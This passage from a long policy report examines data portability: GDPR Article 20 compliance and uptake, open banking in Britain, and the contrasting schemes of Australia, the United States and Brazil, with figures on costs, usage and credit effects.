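The definition of compliance was lenient too. The testers could not know what a company had observed about them, so they checked only for data they had supplied. A service that returned every comment but no activity log could therefore count as compliant, although it would have failed under the regulators' reading. In 2022, 56% of successful exports contained any observed data, down from 64% in the two previous years. Services with more third-party trackers on their websites, which presumably had more observed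 data to export, tended to export fewer kinds of data.

Companies risked little by ignoring Article 20. Six years after it took effect, a public tracker of GDPR penalties listed only two for violations of it, according to Syrmoudis and colleagues. The European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) counts more than 6,680 GDPR fines in total, worth about €4.2 billion.

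### Few services accept what others export

In the 2020 test, 146 of 190 services (77%) offered no way to import data, and none had an import function made for the files that companies produce under Article 20. Map services, which improve with observed data about where people go, accepted no imported data. Over the following two years, only 3 of the 137 services in the longer study expanded what users could import.

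A transfer works only if the old service exports the data and the new one imports it. In 2020, 31% of services in the longer study sent a compliant export and 30% accepted some kind of import. If the two were unrelated, a transfer between two services picked at random would have worked about 9% of the time (0.31 × 0.30). Only 8% of services accepted data for all their main functions, and requiring that of the new service lowers the figure to about 2.5%. People normally move between similar services, so their real chances varied by industry. Shops and travel sites accepted almost nothing, while email and productivity services accepted much more.

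Syrmoudis and colleagues found that more popular services exported more kinds of data and offered more ways to import them. Economic models had suggested the reverse, that market leaders would release as little as they could and smaller rivals would be eager to import. The differences were modest. On a scale from 1 to 4, the most popular group averaged 2.93 for exports and 1.58 for imports, compared with 2.57 and 1.33 for the least popular. In the three-year study, the pattern held for exports, but popularity no longer had a statistically significant effect on imports, although the paper's abstract lists such an effect.

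The researchers suggest, plausibly, that the leaders are generous because they lose little while hardly anyone can use the files elsewhere. They expect leaders to become less forthcoming once direct transfers work. Smaller services may also export less because they observe less about their users. An import tool is expensive to build and maintain when the exporting service can change its file structure at any time.

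Banks accepted data more readily, probably because a separate EU directive obliges them to help customers move accounts. Almost all fitness trackers did too, apparently without any law requiring it, because a runner's past workouts are useful to them. Many other services also took data when it was easy to get. In the 2020 test, 45% of services could import some data from an account with another company, usually through a login button, and Facebook and Google were by far the most common sources. But the source company decides what to share through these connections, so a rival that relies on them depends on the market leader's willingness to share.

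### Awareness and use

Many Europeans who have heard of the GDPR may not know that Article 20 gives them a right to data portability. In a 2024 EU survey, 72% of respondents had heard of the regulation and 40% knew what it was. In a 2020 German survey that Reimsbach-Kounatze and Molnar cite, 26% knew they had a right to data portability and fewer than 7% had ever used it. Use may have been higher elsewhere, since Syrmoudis and colleagues mention a 2019 survey in which 6% to 19% of respondents, depending on the country, said they had exercised the right. The usage figures include anyone who had used the right at least once with any company, so the share of one company's users who took their data to a competitor must be far smaller.

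About a quarter of the German respondents said they had wanted to leave a provider over trust, privacy or security but had not moved their data to a new one. The main obstacles were fear of losing social contacts, fear of losing data and content, and not knowing how to switch. Article 20 can help with the loss of data and content, but it cannot bring a person's friends to a new social network.

The European Commission's *Data protection as a pillar of citizens’ empowerment* (2020), its first review of the GDPR, concluded that portability had clear potential but was not fully used. People used it effectively in only a few sectors, such as banking and telecommunications, which the Commission partly blamed on a lack of technical standards. CERRE's *Two years of GDPR* (2020), published the same day, reported little sign that people were exercising the right or that companies were making it convenient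 to do so.

Four years later, companies told the European Commission that people used the right of access most, and that requests to erase data were increasing. The Commission's discussion of portability gives no figures on how often people use the right, but lists newer laws meant to complement Article 20. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Molnar describe portability rights in privacy laws as "largely dormant".

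### Whether Article 20 changed any market

None of these studies finds an effect of Article 20 on market shares or entry. The compliance tests recorded only what companies would export and import. The economic predictions therefore remain untested, including one from a 2019 model by Krämer and Stüdlein in which the incumbent's price falls and the entrant's rises, as in Buehler and Haucap's model of phone operators.

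The effect of Article 20 would be hard to measure. It took effect across the EU on a single day, along with the rest of the GDPR, so researchers cannot compare early and late adopters as they did with phone number portability. Comparing Europeans with people elsewhere would not isolate the effect either, because many companies voluntarily extended some GDPR rights to customers outside the EU.

The indirect evidence suggests that the right had a very small effect. Few people knew of it, fewer used it, about a third of services complied fully in any year, and most services had no way to accept the data. The mere threat of losing toll-free customers did discipline AT&T, but those customers were large businesses that knew exactly when they could leave and that their numbers would still work, while most users of online services had no such assurance.

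### Concentration after the GDPR

A separate finding about the GDPR, often raised in debates about competition, concerns the outside technology vendors that websites use for services such as advertising and audience measurement. Many of these vendors collect visitors' personal data. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, tracked the vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after GDPR enforcement began in May 2018. In the following week, websites' use of vendors for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the largest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

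A leading vendor can lose customers and still gain share if its rivals lose proportionally more. Suppose 60 websites use the leader and 40 use a smaller rival. If the leader loses 3 and the rival loses 12, total use falls by 15%, but the leader's share rises from 60% to 67% (57 out of 85). Vendors owned by Facebook and Google gained relative to others. According to Johnson and colleagues, the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had faded by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising vendors, whom regulators examined most closely.

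This evidence concerns the GDPR as a whole and does not show an effect of portability. The change came from websites choosing suppliers, perhaps to limit their legal risk, rather than from people taking their personal data to a competitor. It also came within a week, when companies had barely begun to answer portability requests. The evidence does show that a privacy law can favour large firms even as it gives individuals new rights, so a rise in concentration after May 2018 would not prove that Article 20 had backfired.

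Article 20 could burden small firms more than large ones, since it applies to companies of every size. If a compliant export tool cost €50,000, it would cost half a cent per user for a service with 10 million users and €5 per user for one with 10,000. The Commission's 2020 review rejected exemptions based on size alone because a small company can also handle data in risky ways. Syrmoudis and colleagues suggest lighter duties for companies with low turnover, which could then spend more on import tools.

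### Continuous access to gatekeepers' data

The EU's Digital Markets Act, adopted in 2022, takes this asymmetric approach by applying to gatekeepers, the large platforms that the Commission designates under it. Article 6(9) requires gatekeepers to give users effective portability of their data free of charge, including continuous and real-time access. Article 6(9) concerns one person's data at a time, whereas Article 6(11) covers sharing search data with rival search engines.

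Continuous access differs most clearly from Article 20 when a service needs fresh data. Suppose someone wants an independent app to recommend videos based on what they watch on a large platform. Under Article 20 they could request a file, wait up to a month, upload it, and repeat this whenever the recommendations became stale. With continuous access they would give permission only once. The app's developer would also have a better reason to build an import function, because each user would bring a steady supply of data instead of a single file.

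The compliance tests ended in spring 2022, so they cannot show whether this stronger duty works better. Reimsbach-Kounatze and Molnar expect that where a dominant platform has little competition, portability will do more for neighbouring and complementary services than for direct challengers. The video app in the example is a complementary service that could make the platform more useful to its viewers without taking any of them away.

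Some of the companies involved began building shared transfer tools before the Act. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Twitter founded the Data Transfer Project in 2018, and Apple took part too. Each service builds an adapter that translates between its own data format and a small set of common ones. Connecting ten services directly to one another would take 90 one-way links, while a shared system needs only ten adapters. In 2022 Google, Meta and Apple set up a non-profit, the Data Transfer Initiative, to continue the work.

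The project released its first full version in March 2023. A year later it still had few participants, though they were prominent, and Syrmoudis and colleagues caution that it may reflect the interests of the large companies behind it. A tool that moves photos from one large company's storage service to another's makes switching easier for their customers but does little for a new company that has not built an adapter.

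Other EU laws fill gaps in Article 20. The Data Act, adopted in 2023, covers data from connected devices such as smart appliances. It gives rights to companies as well as individuals, includes non-personal data, and applies regardless of the data holder's legal basis. It also requires manufacturers to design their products, or the servers behind them, so that portability is technically possible. In July 2024 the European Commission listed further portability rights, for platform workers, health records and financial data, on which EU lawmakers were still negotiating or had reached political agreement. Through these laws, legislators have moved away from one general right and towards specific duties for different kinds of data.

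## Open banking in Britain and across countries

Open banking is the most thoroughly studied of these specific duties. It requires banks to give other companies continuous access to a customer's account data when the customer agrees. Babina, Bahaj and colleagues (2025), in *Customer data access and fintech entry*, count 49 countries that have adopted such policies. Many companies already wanted the data that open banking made available, whereas Article 20 often left people with files that no other company would accept. In Britain, the competition authority also made the largest banks agree on how to deliver the data.

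### What a bank knows about its own customers

A bank can see from a customer's current account when they get paid, how much is left at the end of the month and which bills went unpaid. These records help predict whether the customer will repay a loan. A rival lender usually has only a credit report, which mainly covers past borrowing, and the applicant's answers on a form.

Suppose 100 people apply for the same loan and 10 of them will default. Their bank has seen their accounts and recognises 8 of the 10, so it refuses those 8 and offers the other 92 a rate of 6%. A rival that has not seen the accounts cannot tell the applicants apart. If it offers 7%, it will attract only the 8 people the bank refused, all of whom will default. If it offers 5%, it will win all 100 and suffer 10 defaults, where the bank would have had 2. Economists call this the winner's curse, because winning a borrower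 may mean that a better-informed lender turned them down. The rival will often make no offer, so the bank can charge good borrowers more than it could if its competitors had the same information.

Most of this advantage is within-user learning, which portability can transfer to a new lender. The bank's across-user learning, such as which spending patterns tend to precede default, isn't transferred, so the new lender has to get it from its own loans or other sources.

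### From the customer to the app to the bank

Suppose someone wants a loan from a fintech, a company that offers financial services mainly through software. In the lender's app, they agree to share their account history and pick their bank from a list. The app sends them to the bank's app or website, where they log in as usual and confirm the request. The bank then gives the lender a digital key that works only for the data the customer approved.

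The lender's software can use that key to request data through the bank's application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that lets one company's computers get data from another's. The bank sends back balances and transactions, which the lender analyses before setting a rate. The lender never sees the customer's password, and the customer can end the access later. With a separate permission, a provider can also start a payment from the account.

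Fintechs used to get the same data by "screen scraping". Customers handed over their passwords, and the fintech's software logged in as them and copied what was on the page. This was insecure and often failed. Babina and colleagues cite PocketSmith, a budgeting service that in 2023 reported a median success rate of 44% when it connected to Canadian banks through one large data aggregator. They argue that banks were unlikely to offer something better at a reasonable price, because each bank is the only seller of its customers' data and would charge so much that too few companies would buy.

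### The order to nine British banks

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated retail banking and found that competition was not working well. It imposed some of its remedies through *The Retail Banking Market Investigation Order 2017*, which applied to the nine largest banks in Great Britain and Northern Ireland. FinTech Futures' *CMA clamps down on open banking implementation* lists these as Barclays, Lloyds, Santander, Danske, HSBC, RBS, Bank of Ireland, Nationwide and AIB.

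The banks had to develop two common standards by 13 January 2018, as Out-Law News explained in *CMA order puts onus on industry to set detail of open banking*. One was for public information such as product terms, and the other was for reading customers' account data and making payments. Common standards save newcomers a lot of work. If nine banks had each chosen their own design, the 145 providers now authorised in Britain would have had to write up to 1,305 versions of the connecting software in total.

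The order also set up the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), funded by the nine banks and headed by an independent trustee. According to API Evangelist's *CMA Open Banking Order*, OBIE wrote the specification, tested whether the banks' systems followed it and ran a directory of participants. Nobody did any of these jobs for Article 20. Companies that request the data pay the banks nothing, an arrangement that banks in some other countries have disputed.

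The CMA could enforce the order in court, as Mondaq noted in *UK Competition and Markets Authority publishes order*. In April 2019 it issued formal directions to five of the nine banks because they had missed deadlines, mainly for making the service work in their mobile apps, according to OBIE's *CMA Issues Directions to 5 Banks* (2019). The other four had delivered on time.

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) took effect on the same day in January 2018. It covers payment accounts across the banking industry, while the CMA order covers nine banks, and it combines data access with stricter security rules for online payments. PSD2 required banks to share data, but regulators in most European countries did not write the technical specifications for sharing it.

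*The Effects of Open Banking on FinTech Firms’ Dynamics and Funding Structure* (Alonso-Robisco, Carbó and colleagues, 2026) compares 50 Spanish payment fintechs with 373 other fintechs from 2014 to 2022. After PSD2, the payment firms' return on assets rose by 24 percentage points relative to the others, mainly because their revenue grew. They also raised more money from shareholders and relied less on long-term bank loans.

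Only nine of the 50 firms had a licence to read bank accounts or start payments from them. The rest were businesses such as electronic wallets and payment gateways, which the new security rules also affected. The estimate therefore covers PSD2 as a whole and is weak evidence about the effect of data access alone. The period also includes the pandemic, when many people began to pay online, which could have helped payment firms more than other fintechs.

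### Venture investment after adoption

Babina and colleagues collected open banking policies by hand for 168 countries. By October 2021, 80 governments had taken at least some steps toward open banking and 49 had adopted their main policies. Among governments that had decided these questions, 88% required banks to share data and 39% set technical specifications. Only 18% required companies that receive data to share their own in return. Regulators cited innovation as a goal in 97% of cases and competition in 82%.

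Countries where more people were comfortable sharing financial data with fintechs adopted open banking policies sooner. This finding is based on 27 countries and a 2019 survey, conducted after several of them had already adopted the policies.

The researchers measured entry by counting venture capital investments in fintechs from 2011 to 2021. They compared the change in each country that adopted a policy with the change over the same years in other countries in its region, most of which adopted later. If deals doubled in a country that adopted a policy and rose by half in one that had not yet done so, the estimated effect would be an increase of a third (2 divided by 1.5).

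In an April 2024 manuscript, Babina and colleagues estimate that adopting open banking raised the number of fintech deals by about 36% (0.31 log points) and the money invested by about 139% (0.87 log points). For the median country, which had 19 deals worth $89 million in a year, that is about 7 more deals and $125 million more investment. An April 2022 version estimated a 50% increase in investment, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

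Several details suggest that the policies caused the increase. Before adoption, investment had not been growing faster in the adopting countries than elsewhere, and it jumped around the time they adopted the policies. The rise came from policies that required banks to share data. Deals in alternative lending roughly doubled, while investment did not increase in digital assets such as cryptocurrency, where bank data is of little use.

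However, the sample is small, with only 21 countries. The 10 in the EU count as one case because they adopted the same directive, which leaves at most 12 separate cases. The researchers adjust for venture investment outside fintech, but this would not remove the effect of other support that a government may give fintechs when it adopts open banking.

Venture investment is also an indirect measure of competition. Investors fund startups they expect to make money from, but those startups may later fail or sell themselves to a bank. A startup that raises money twice counts as two deals. Some of these firms do not compete with banks. Deals rose by between 62% and 84% in a group of categories that includes financial IT and regulatory technology, two fields in which many companies sell software to banks.

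### British borrowers and small firms

In February 2020 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, asked 4,310 people with a bank account whether they used products that rely on open banking. Among those who knew, 8.6% used apps for financial advice, budgeting or saving, and 5.5% used services related to credit. Few people used both, so about 13% used at least one.

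Babina and colleagues found that users of the credit services were 12.6 percentage points more likely than similar people to have a credit card and 10.8 points more likely to have a personal loan. They were no more likely to have a student loan or a pawnbroker's loan, for which account data should matter little. Users of the advice apps rated their own financial knowledge 0.37 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. These are correlations, which may arise because people who already want to borrow sign up for credit services and people who already follow their finances closely choose advice apps.

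Stronger evidence comes from small businesses, under a separate British scheme called Commercial Credit Data Sharing. From 2017, the scheme required nine large banks to share a business customer's account data with other lenders if the customer agreed. It applied only to businesses with annual sales below £25 million. The researchers could therefore compare businesses with 2016 sales of £10 million to £25 million with businesses that were too large to qualify, with sales of £25 million to £40 million. The comparison covered the three years before and after the scheme began.

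In an average year, about 53 of every 1,000 businesses borrowed from a lender they had not used in the previous three years. The scheme raised that number by about 15 among eligible businesses. About nine of the 15 borrowed from non-bank lenders. The effect came entirely from customers of the nine banks that had to share data, which makes another explanation unlikely.

Businesses that had never borrowed did not benefit. Those with one existing lender became 1.3 percentage points more likely to find a new one, and those with several became 2.8 points more likely. Account data seem to have helped lenders compete for businesses that already looked creditworthy. Eligible businesses that found a new non-bank lender also paid less interest afterwards.

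### When sharing helps everyone and when it does not

Babina and colleagues built a model to explain why the use of the data matters. A customer compares offers from their own bank and from outside firms, and values each one at

value = −α × price + λ × (1 if the firm has the customer's data) + θ × (1 if it is the customer's own bank) + personal taste

Here α is how much the customer cares about price, λ is the benefit of a product tailored to them, and θ is the convenience of staying with their bank. Only the bank can offer λ without open banking, but under open banking, customers who choose to share their data can get λ from any firm. Outside firms pay a fixed cost to enter, and they keep entering until the next one would only break even.

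If firms use the data for financial advice, customers who share it get better advice from more firms, and those who don't share still benefit because the firms compete harder.

Credit is different because lenders can also use the data to estimate what a borrower is likely to cost them. Suppose half of 100 borrowers cost a lender 4% a year, including expected defaults, and half cost 10%. An outside lender that cannot tell them apart has an average cost of 7%. If 30 of the 50 low-cost borrowers share their data, the average cost of the 70 people who don't share is 8.3%, and the lender has to charge them more, including the 20 low-cost borrowers who didn't share because they value their privacy. If 45 of the low-cost borrowers share, the average cost of the rest rises to 9.5%.

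Privacy concerns protect risky borrowers because many people who refuse to share their data do so for privacy, not to hide poor credit. The researchers fitted the credit version of the model to American mortgages and used the British survey to estimate how much people value privacy. In the fitted model, about 60% of the safest borrowers share their data, and almost none of the medium-risk or high-risk borrowers do. Outside lenders charge people who don't share slightly more than before, but all borrowers are still better off. Some risky borrowers would be worse off if people valued privacy less than about 85% as much as the British survey implies.

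The model's finding that everyone gains depends partly on how it values choice. In the model, each extra lender makes borrowers better off because it may suit someone's taste, and for the riskiest borrowers this benefit outweighs the higher rate. Risky borrowers who see little difference between loans would get little of this benefit but still pay the higher rate.

*Open banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2023) shows that every borrower can end up worse off even when data sharing is voluntary. In its model, a bank and a fintech compete for borrowers, and each uses its own imperfect test to predict whether an applicant will repay. The lender with the less accurate test suffers more from the winner's curse, so it sometimes refuses to lend even when an applicant passes its test. As the gap in accuracy widens, it refuses more often and the other lender can charge more.

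Suppose the bank can spot 6 of every 10 bad borrowers and the fintech 5. If account data lets the fintech spot 7, the gap between them stays the same size and good borrowers benefit. But if the fintech also has better software and other data of its own, it might spot all 10. The gap would then be four times as wide, the bank would withdraw from much of the market, and the fintech could charge borrowers more than the bank used to.

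Borrowers cannot escape this by refusing to share. Once most good borrowers share, lenders assume that those who refuse are risky and charge them more. Each good borrower is better off sharing when the others share, although all of them would have been better off without the scheme. He and colleagues add that letting banks sell the data would not avoid the problem, because a bank is willing to sell in much the same conditions that cause it.

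The two papers differ mainly in their assumptions about new lenders entering the market. In Babina and colleagues' model, lenders keep entering until they stop making extra profit. The model by He and colleagues starts with a single fintech. They acknowledge that the harm disappears if several fintechs are about equally good at judging borrowers, but persists if one of them, such as a giant technology company, is far better than the rest. The rise in venture deals favours Babina and colleagues' more optimistic model, but the number of entrants matters less than whether the best one has close competitors. Neither paper has data showing that open banking made borrowers as a whole worse off.

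### New services and displaced banks

Use in Britain has grown considerably since the 2020 survey. Open Banking Limited's *New analysis reveals £43bn annual open banking opportunity for the UK economy* (2026) reports more than 17.51 million user connections and 145 authorised providers. People and businesses made 36.04 million open banking payments in January 2026. By July, total payments since the start had passed one billion, according to Open Banking Limited, which replaced OBIE.

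Fewer than 17.51 million people use open banking, because someone with accounts at several banking brands can count as several connections, as The Payments Association notes in *The state of open banking payments in the UK in 2026*. Open Banking Limited's *Open Banking Impact Report*, which uses data from the nine banks, gives a better measure of uptake. The share of consumers and businesses using open banking rose from 1 in 17 in March 2021 to 1 in 5 in March 2025. The 2025 share is well above the rate of Article 20 use in the German survey.

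How much a bank loses depends on what the customer does.

| What the customer does | What the newcomer gains | What the bank keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a budgeting app | Fees or commissions | The account, the deposits and any loans |
| Pays a shop straight from the account | Fees from the shop | The account and the deposits, but perhaps less card income |
| Borrows from another lender | Interest | The account and the deposits |
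| Moves the current account | Deposits, fees and a better chance to lend | Only the products the customer leaves behind |

Most of the growth the industry reports is in payments, which still come out of a bank account and compete mainly with cards and direct debits. According to the FCA's *Open banking update*, 16% of open banking transactions are variable recurring payments, which let customers set up automatic payments with more control than a direct debit allows. Companies that offer such services have entered the market alongside the banks and depend on them. The CMA (2021) says open banking aims to help new and innovative services, so by that standard the order has worked.

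None of these studies estimates how open banking changed the large banks' shares of current accounts or loans, which is where displacement would show up. The small-business results come closest, but under the scheme only about nine more businesses in every 1,000 went to a new non-bank lender each year. Those businesses seem to have borrowed more in total, so some of the new loans added to bank lending instead of replacing it. There is also little evidence on whether banks cut their rates to keep customers. The FCA survey did not record what interest people paid, and the small-business data show lower interest costs only for firms that found a new lender.

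Changes other than open banking could explain any fall in the large banks' share of current accounts since 2018. Since 2013, a separate service in Britain has let customers move their account and regular payments to a new bank within seven working days without using open banking. App-based banks such as Monzo and Starling, which have attracted millions of customers, launched before the January 2018 deadline for open banking. The CMA's 2017 remedies also included rules on overdraft charges and on publishing service quality, which could have affected switching.

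Open banking may give people less reason to switch banks. A customer who likes a new bank's budgeting tools can get similar ones from an independent app and keep having their salary paid into their existing bank. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare account closures and bank lending between customers who could share their data and similar customers who could not. Babina and colleagues made this kind of comparison for new loans on either side of the £25 million limit.

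## Open banking in Australia, the United States and Brazil

By March 2025, seven years after Britain's order took effect, one in five consumers and businesses there used open banking. Australia launched a more ambitious scheme in July 2020, but at the end of 2023 only about one in 320 bank customers was using it. Large numbers of Americans were sharing their bank data with apps before any rule required banks to cooperate. Brazil's central bank required the largest banks to take part and tied data sharing to a payment system that most adults already used.

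### Australia's Consumer Data Right

Australia's parliament created the Consumer Data Right (CDR) in 2019 and let the government extend it across the economy one sector at a time. The four largest banks began sharing customers' data in July 2020, smaller banks a year later and energy companies in late 2022. The data travel through an API with the customer's consent, much as in Britain, but recipients face stricter rules. A company that wants data directly from a bank needs accreditation from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which requires insurance, independently checked security and membership of a dispute resolution scheme. Privacy rules stricter than the general Privacy Act then apply to the data and to anything the company derives from them. *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025), a report by the Productivity Commission, the government's independent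 research body, judges these requirements too burdensome for most sectors.

Australia's data-sharing systems were also expensive to build. Accenture's *Consumer Data Right Strategic Review* (2024), written for the banks' trade association, estimates that banks spent about A$1.5 billion between 2018 and 2023. Banks in its survey reported A$1.1 billion, and Accenture scaled this up to include banks and costs the survey missed. Richards's *CDR Compliance Costs* (2024), a review for the government, found that costs ranged from under A$1 million to well over A$100 million per company. One reason for the high costs was that the technical standards kept changing, with more than 20 versions in about three and a half years.

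Australia's open banking scheme was meant to strengthen competition, but from 2021 to 2023 it cost smaller banks about 0.7% of their operating revenue and the largest banks about 0.2%. By the end of 2023, smaller banks had spent about A$6,100 for each customer who had ever shared data, and the largest had spent about A$2,800. These averages should fall as more people join, because most of the money went to building the system. Spending in 2023 alone was about A$800 per new customer, down from A$14,500 in 2021.

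By the end of 2023, only 0.31% of customers had an active arrangement to share their bank data. The year began with 79,000 such arrangements and customers made 324,000 new ones, but 206,000 lapsed or ended when customers withdrew consent, leaving 197,000. A lapse isn't always a failure, since someone who shares data for a single loan application has no reason to continue. But Accenture doubts that this explains much of the loss, because few of the companies receiving data offered loans.

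### Why so few Australians used it

In August 2024 the minister responsible for Australia's Consumer Data Right (CDR) called it "a good idea, badly executed" in the Australian Treasury's *Address to the Committee for Economic Development of Australia*, and promised to simplify the scheme. People who had worked with it disagreed about what had gone wrong.

The banks' review suggests that demand was weak. Accenture found that the average customer had barely more than one data-sharing arrangement, and that five companies held about three-quarters of the arrangements it could trace. Of the 83 companies receiving data, 70 had fewer than 1,000 arrangements each. But Australians were quick to adopt other banking tools. Three years after the launch of a new payment network, they had registered 10 million PayIDs, which let people receive money using a phone number or email address.

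Companies that receive the data blame the rules. WeMoney, a personal finance app, told the Productivity Commission that customers who had shared their data with it could not easily pass that data on to a lender. A small business often has to appoint a representative before it can share any data, which can require several paper forms and an in-person identity check, even if someone already manages its account online.

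Poor data were another obstacle. The Treasury has observed that some banks may see the scheme as a threat, and that their cost-cutting can lead to poor data and inconvenient processes for customers. In 2025 National Australia Bank paid A$751,200 over alleged data quality problems, and Commonwealth Bank paid about A$792,000 for alleged breaches that included failing to enable sharing for some business accounts, according to FX News Group's *CBA pays $792k in penalties for alleged breaches*. Each penalty was less than 0.1% of the A$847 million that the largest banks reported spending on the scheme, so a bank had little financial reason to fix an expensive fault. On 5 October 2026 the ACCC (2026) still listed gaps at the major banks, including some trust accounts at Commonwealth Bank.

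Finally, apps can read an account but cannot act on it. In August 2024 Australia's Parliament passed a law that would let customers authorise an app to make payments or open and close accounts. The government said it would not rush to put this into practice until the rest of the scheme was working. In Britain, payments account for most of the growth the industry reports.

Use has since grown quickly, which counts against the idea that Australians did not want the service. Companies served about 821,000 consumers in the first half of 2025, 55% more than in the previous six months, though this total may include some people twice. In July 2026 Cyber Daily reported an ACCC figure of more than 1.3 million users, which was up about 135% in a year but still only about one Australian in twenty. That growth rate implies about 550,000 users in mid-2025, so the ACCC figure and the 821,000 probably measure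 different things.

This growth came without payment functions, so their absence cannot fully explain low use either. Simpler rules may explain part of the growth. The government let customers give several consents in one step, a change announced in the Australian Treasury's *Consumer Data Right rule changes to drive consumer take up* (2024), and required companies to share only two years of history instead of seven. Mortgage brokers, who arrange most Australian home loans, also gained full access, and lending is now among the most common uses. But active arrangements had already more than doubled during 2023, before these changes, so some of the growth would probably have happened anyway.

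Non-bank lenders joined the scheme in July 2026 and had to start sharing customers' data in stages from 9 November, according to Mallesons' *Loan behold*. One proposal to exempt small banks would have let 55 institutions opt out and kept 22 in the scheme. The exemption would relieve the banks with the highest relative costs and affect few current users, because the remaining 22 account for 98% of existing data-sharing arrangements. The Productivity Commission advised against it because lenders and apps need one system that reaches everyone, and customers of the exempt banks might go back to handing over their passwords.

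### Sharing without a rule in the United States

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave Americans a right to their financial data and left the details to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which took 14 years to finish a rule. In the meantime, fintechs relied on screen scraping, usually through data aggregators such as Plaid, which connect to thousands of banks and sell that connection to apps. Some large banks later signed private agreements with aggregators to use APIs instead of passwords, and an industry body, the Financial Data Exchange, developed a common standard. The CFPB estimated in 2023 that at least 100 million consumers had given a third party access to their account data. The agreements made sharing safer, but each bank could still decide which data to release and on what terms.

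The CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) would have ended that discretion. It required banks, credit unions and other providers to make data available, free of charge, to customers and to companies those customers authorised. An authorised company had to ask the customer again after a year to keep its access. The largest institutions had until April 2026 to comply and the smallest covered ones until April 2030.

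Banks challenged the rule in court. After the change of administration in 2025, the CFPB asked the court to strike down its own rule, then announced in July that it would rewrite the rule instead, according to Cooley's *CFPB Reconsiders Section 1033 Rule*. On 29 October 2025, a federal judge in Kentucky suspended the deadlines and found that the banks were likely to win, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Likely to Take Quicker Route in Revising Open Banking Rule*.

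In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had told aggregators it would start charging them for customers' data. By November the bank had signed paid agreements with several of them, including Plaid, according to CNBC.

In August 2026 the CFPB sent a replacement rule to the White House for review, usually one of the last steps before a proposal goes out for public comment (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review*, 2026). The text was not yet public, but PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* cites a law firm's report that the bureau was considering letting banks charge after a certain number of free requests. Berry's *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (2026) reports that experts expected either banks or fintechs to sue, depending on what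 the rule allowed. Sixteen years after Congress passed section 1033, Americans still had no rule they could enforce, and the price of access depended on the bank.

### What a fee per request does

Suppose a budgeting app earns $3.00 a month from each user and spends $2.50 of it on everything except data, which leaves 50 cents. Each user has connected two accounts, and the app checks each account four times a day, or 240 requests in a 30-day month. If banks charge half a cent per request, the data costs $1.20 and the app loses 70 cents a month on each user. The app would break even at about a fifth of a cent per request.

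If the app checked each account only once a day, it would make 60 requests costing 30 cents, leaving a profit of 20 cents, but it might warn the user too late that a bill is about to overdraw the account. If the first 100 requests each month were free, daily checks would cost nothing, while checking four times a day would cost 70 cents and still lose money. A lender that makes ten requests before granting a loan worth $200 in profit would pay only 5 cents. Fees per request therefore most affect cheap services that need continuous access, and the bank pays no such fee for its own budgeting tool.

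Banks reply that they pay to build and secure the interface, answer requests and help customers when something goes wrong, while aggregators earn money from the connection. If requests are free, apps have no reason to limit them, and many requests come from software that refreshes accounts when the customer isn't using the app. Australia's A$1.5 billion shows that the costs can be substantial.

This is a good argument for letting banks recover their costs, but a weaker one for letting them choose the price. Most of the Australian money went on building the system, and that cost does not rise each time an app checks a balance. Banks free to set their own fees would also tend to charge too much, as Babina and colleagues argued. In *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025), the CFPB asked for evidence on fees that would "defray the costs" of answering requests. A fee limited to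 those costs might leave most apps viable, but one that also compensated a bank for the business it expects to lose would protect the bank from competition.

### Brazil's compulsory scheme

The Banco Central do Brasil's *Resolução Conjunta nº 1* (2020) set up what is now called Open Finance. The largest banking groups must share data, and smaller institutions can choose to join. An institution that receives data must also share its own, so a bank that opens its records can get data in return. The central bank wrote the rules and supervises the banks that must follow them.

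Brazil probably has the most users of any scheme created by regulation, but some published user figures may count consents rather than people. EY (2025) counted more than 55 million connected "users" after four years and compared them with 14.6 million consents in Britain. According to SB24Horas, the association that runs the Brazilian system has since reported about 100 million active consents from about 30 million people, or more than three each. If EY's 55 million were also consents, they would represent only about 17 million people at the same ratio.

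Open Finance also benefits from Pix, the instant payment system that the central bank launched in November 2020. According to slides by the central bank's governor, Galípolo (2026), at least 170 million people have used Pix, so fewer than one in five of them share data through Open Finance. Customers can use Open Finance to start a Pix payment from another company's app. At first the app had to send them to their bank to confirm the payment. RegAlert's *BCB Resolution No. 541* (2025) describes a rule that required institutions to offer payments without this step to the general public from 22 April 2026. Australia has the legal power to add something similar but has not used that power.

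Brazilians can now also move a loan through Open Finance. In the new bank's app, they authorise the bank to see their existing loan, and it can then make them an offer. Rates on unsecured loans range from 4% to 20% a month, or about 60% to 790% a year when compounded. Some of the difference reflects risk, so a borrower paying 20% cannot expect to get 4%. But a new lender that can see the account is more likely to find people who pay more than their risk justifies.

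Evidence that data sharing has made credit cheaper in Brazil is still lacking. Capgemini's *Open Finance Maturity Index in Brazil* (2026) reports that customers find the system convenient and time-saving but are still not seeing discounts and lower rates. In EY's 2025 report, nearly a third of banks said they had done little more than comply with the rules. Even a fall in interest rates would be hard to attribute to data sharing. *Innovation and Financial Inclusion* (2025), from the fintech association Zetta, lists several other reforms of the same period that could also have lowered rates, including a fuller credit register and easier loan transfers outside Open Finance.

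### Three regimes compared

| | Australia | United States | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uptake | 0.31% of bank customers at the end of 2023; more than 1.3 million users by July 2026 | At least 100 million people by 2023, under no rule | About 30 million people |
| Price of access | Free for the data the rules cover | Up to each bank | Recipients must supply data in return |
| Enforcement | Penalties under A$1 million and a public list of faults | None, since a court suspended the rule | By the central bank, which also supervises the banks |
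| Usefulness to the customer | Budgeting and loan applications, but no payments | Budgeting, payments and loans | Payments, loan switching and a view of several accounts |

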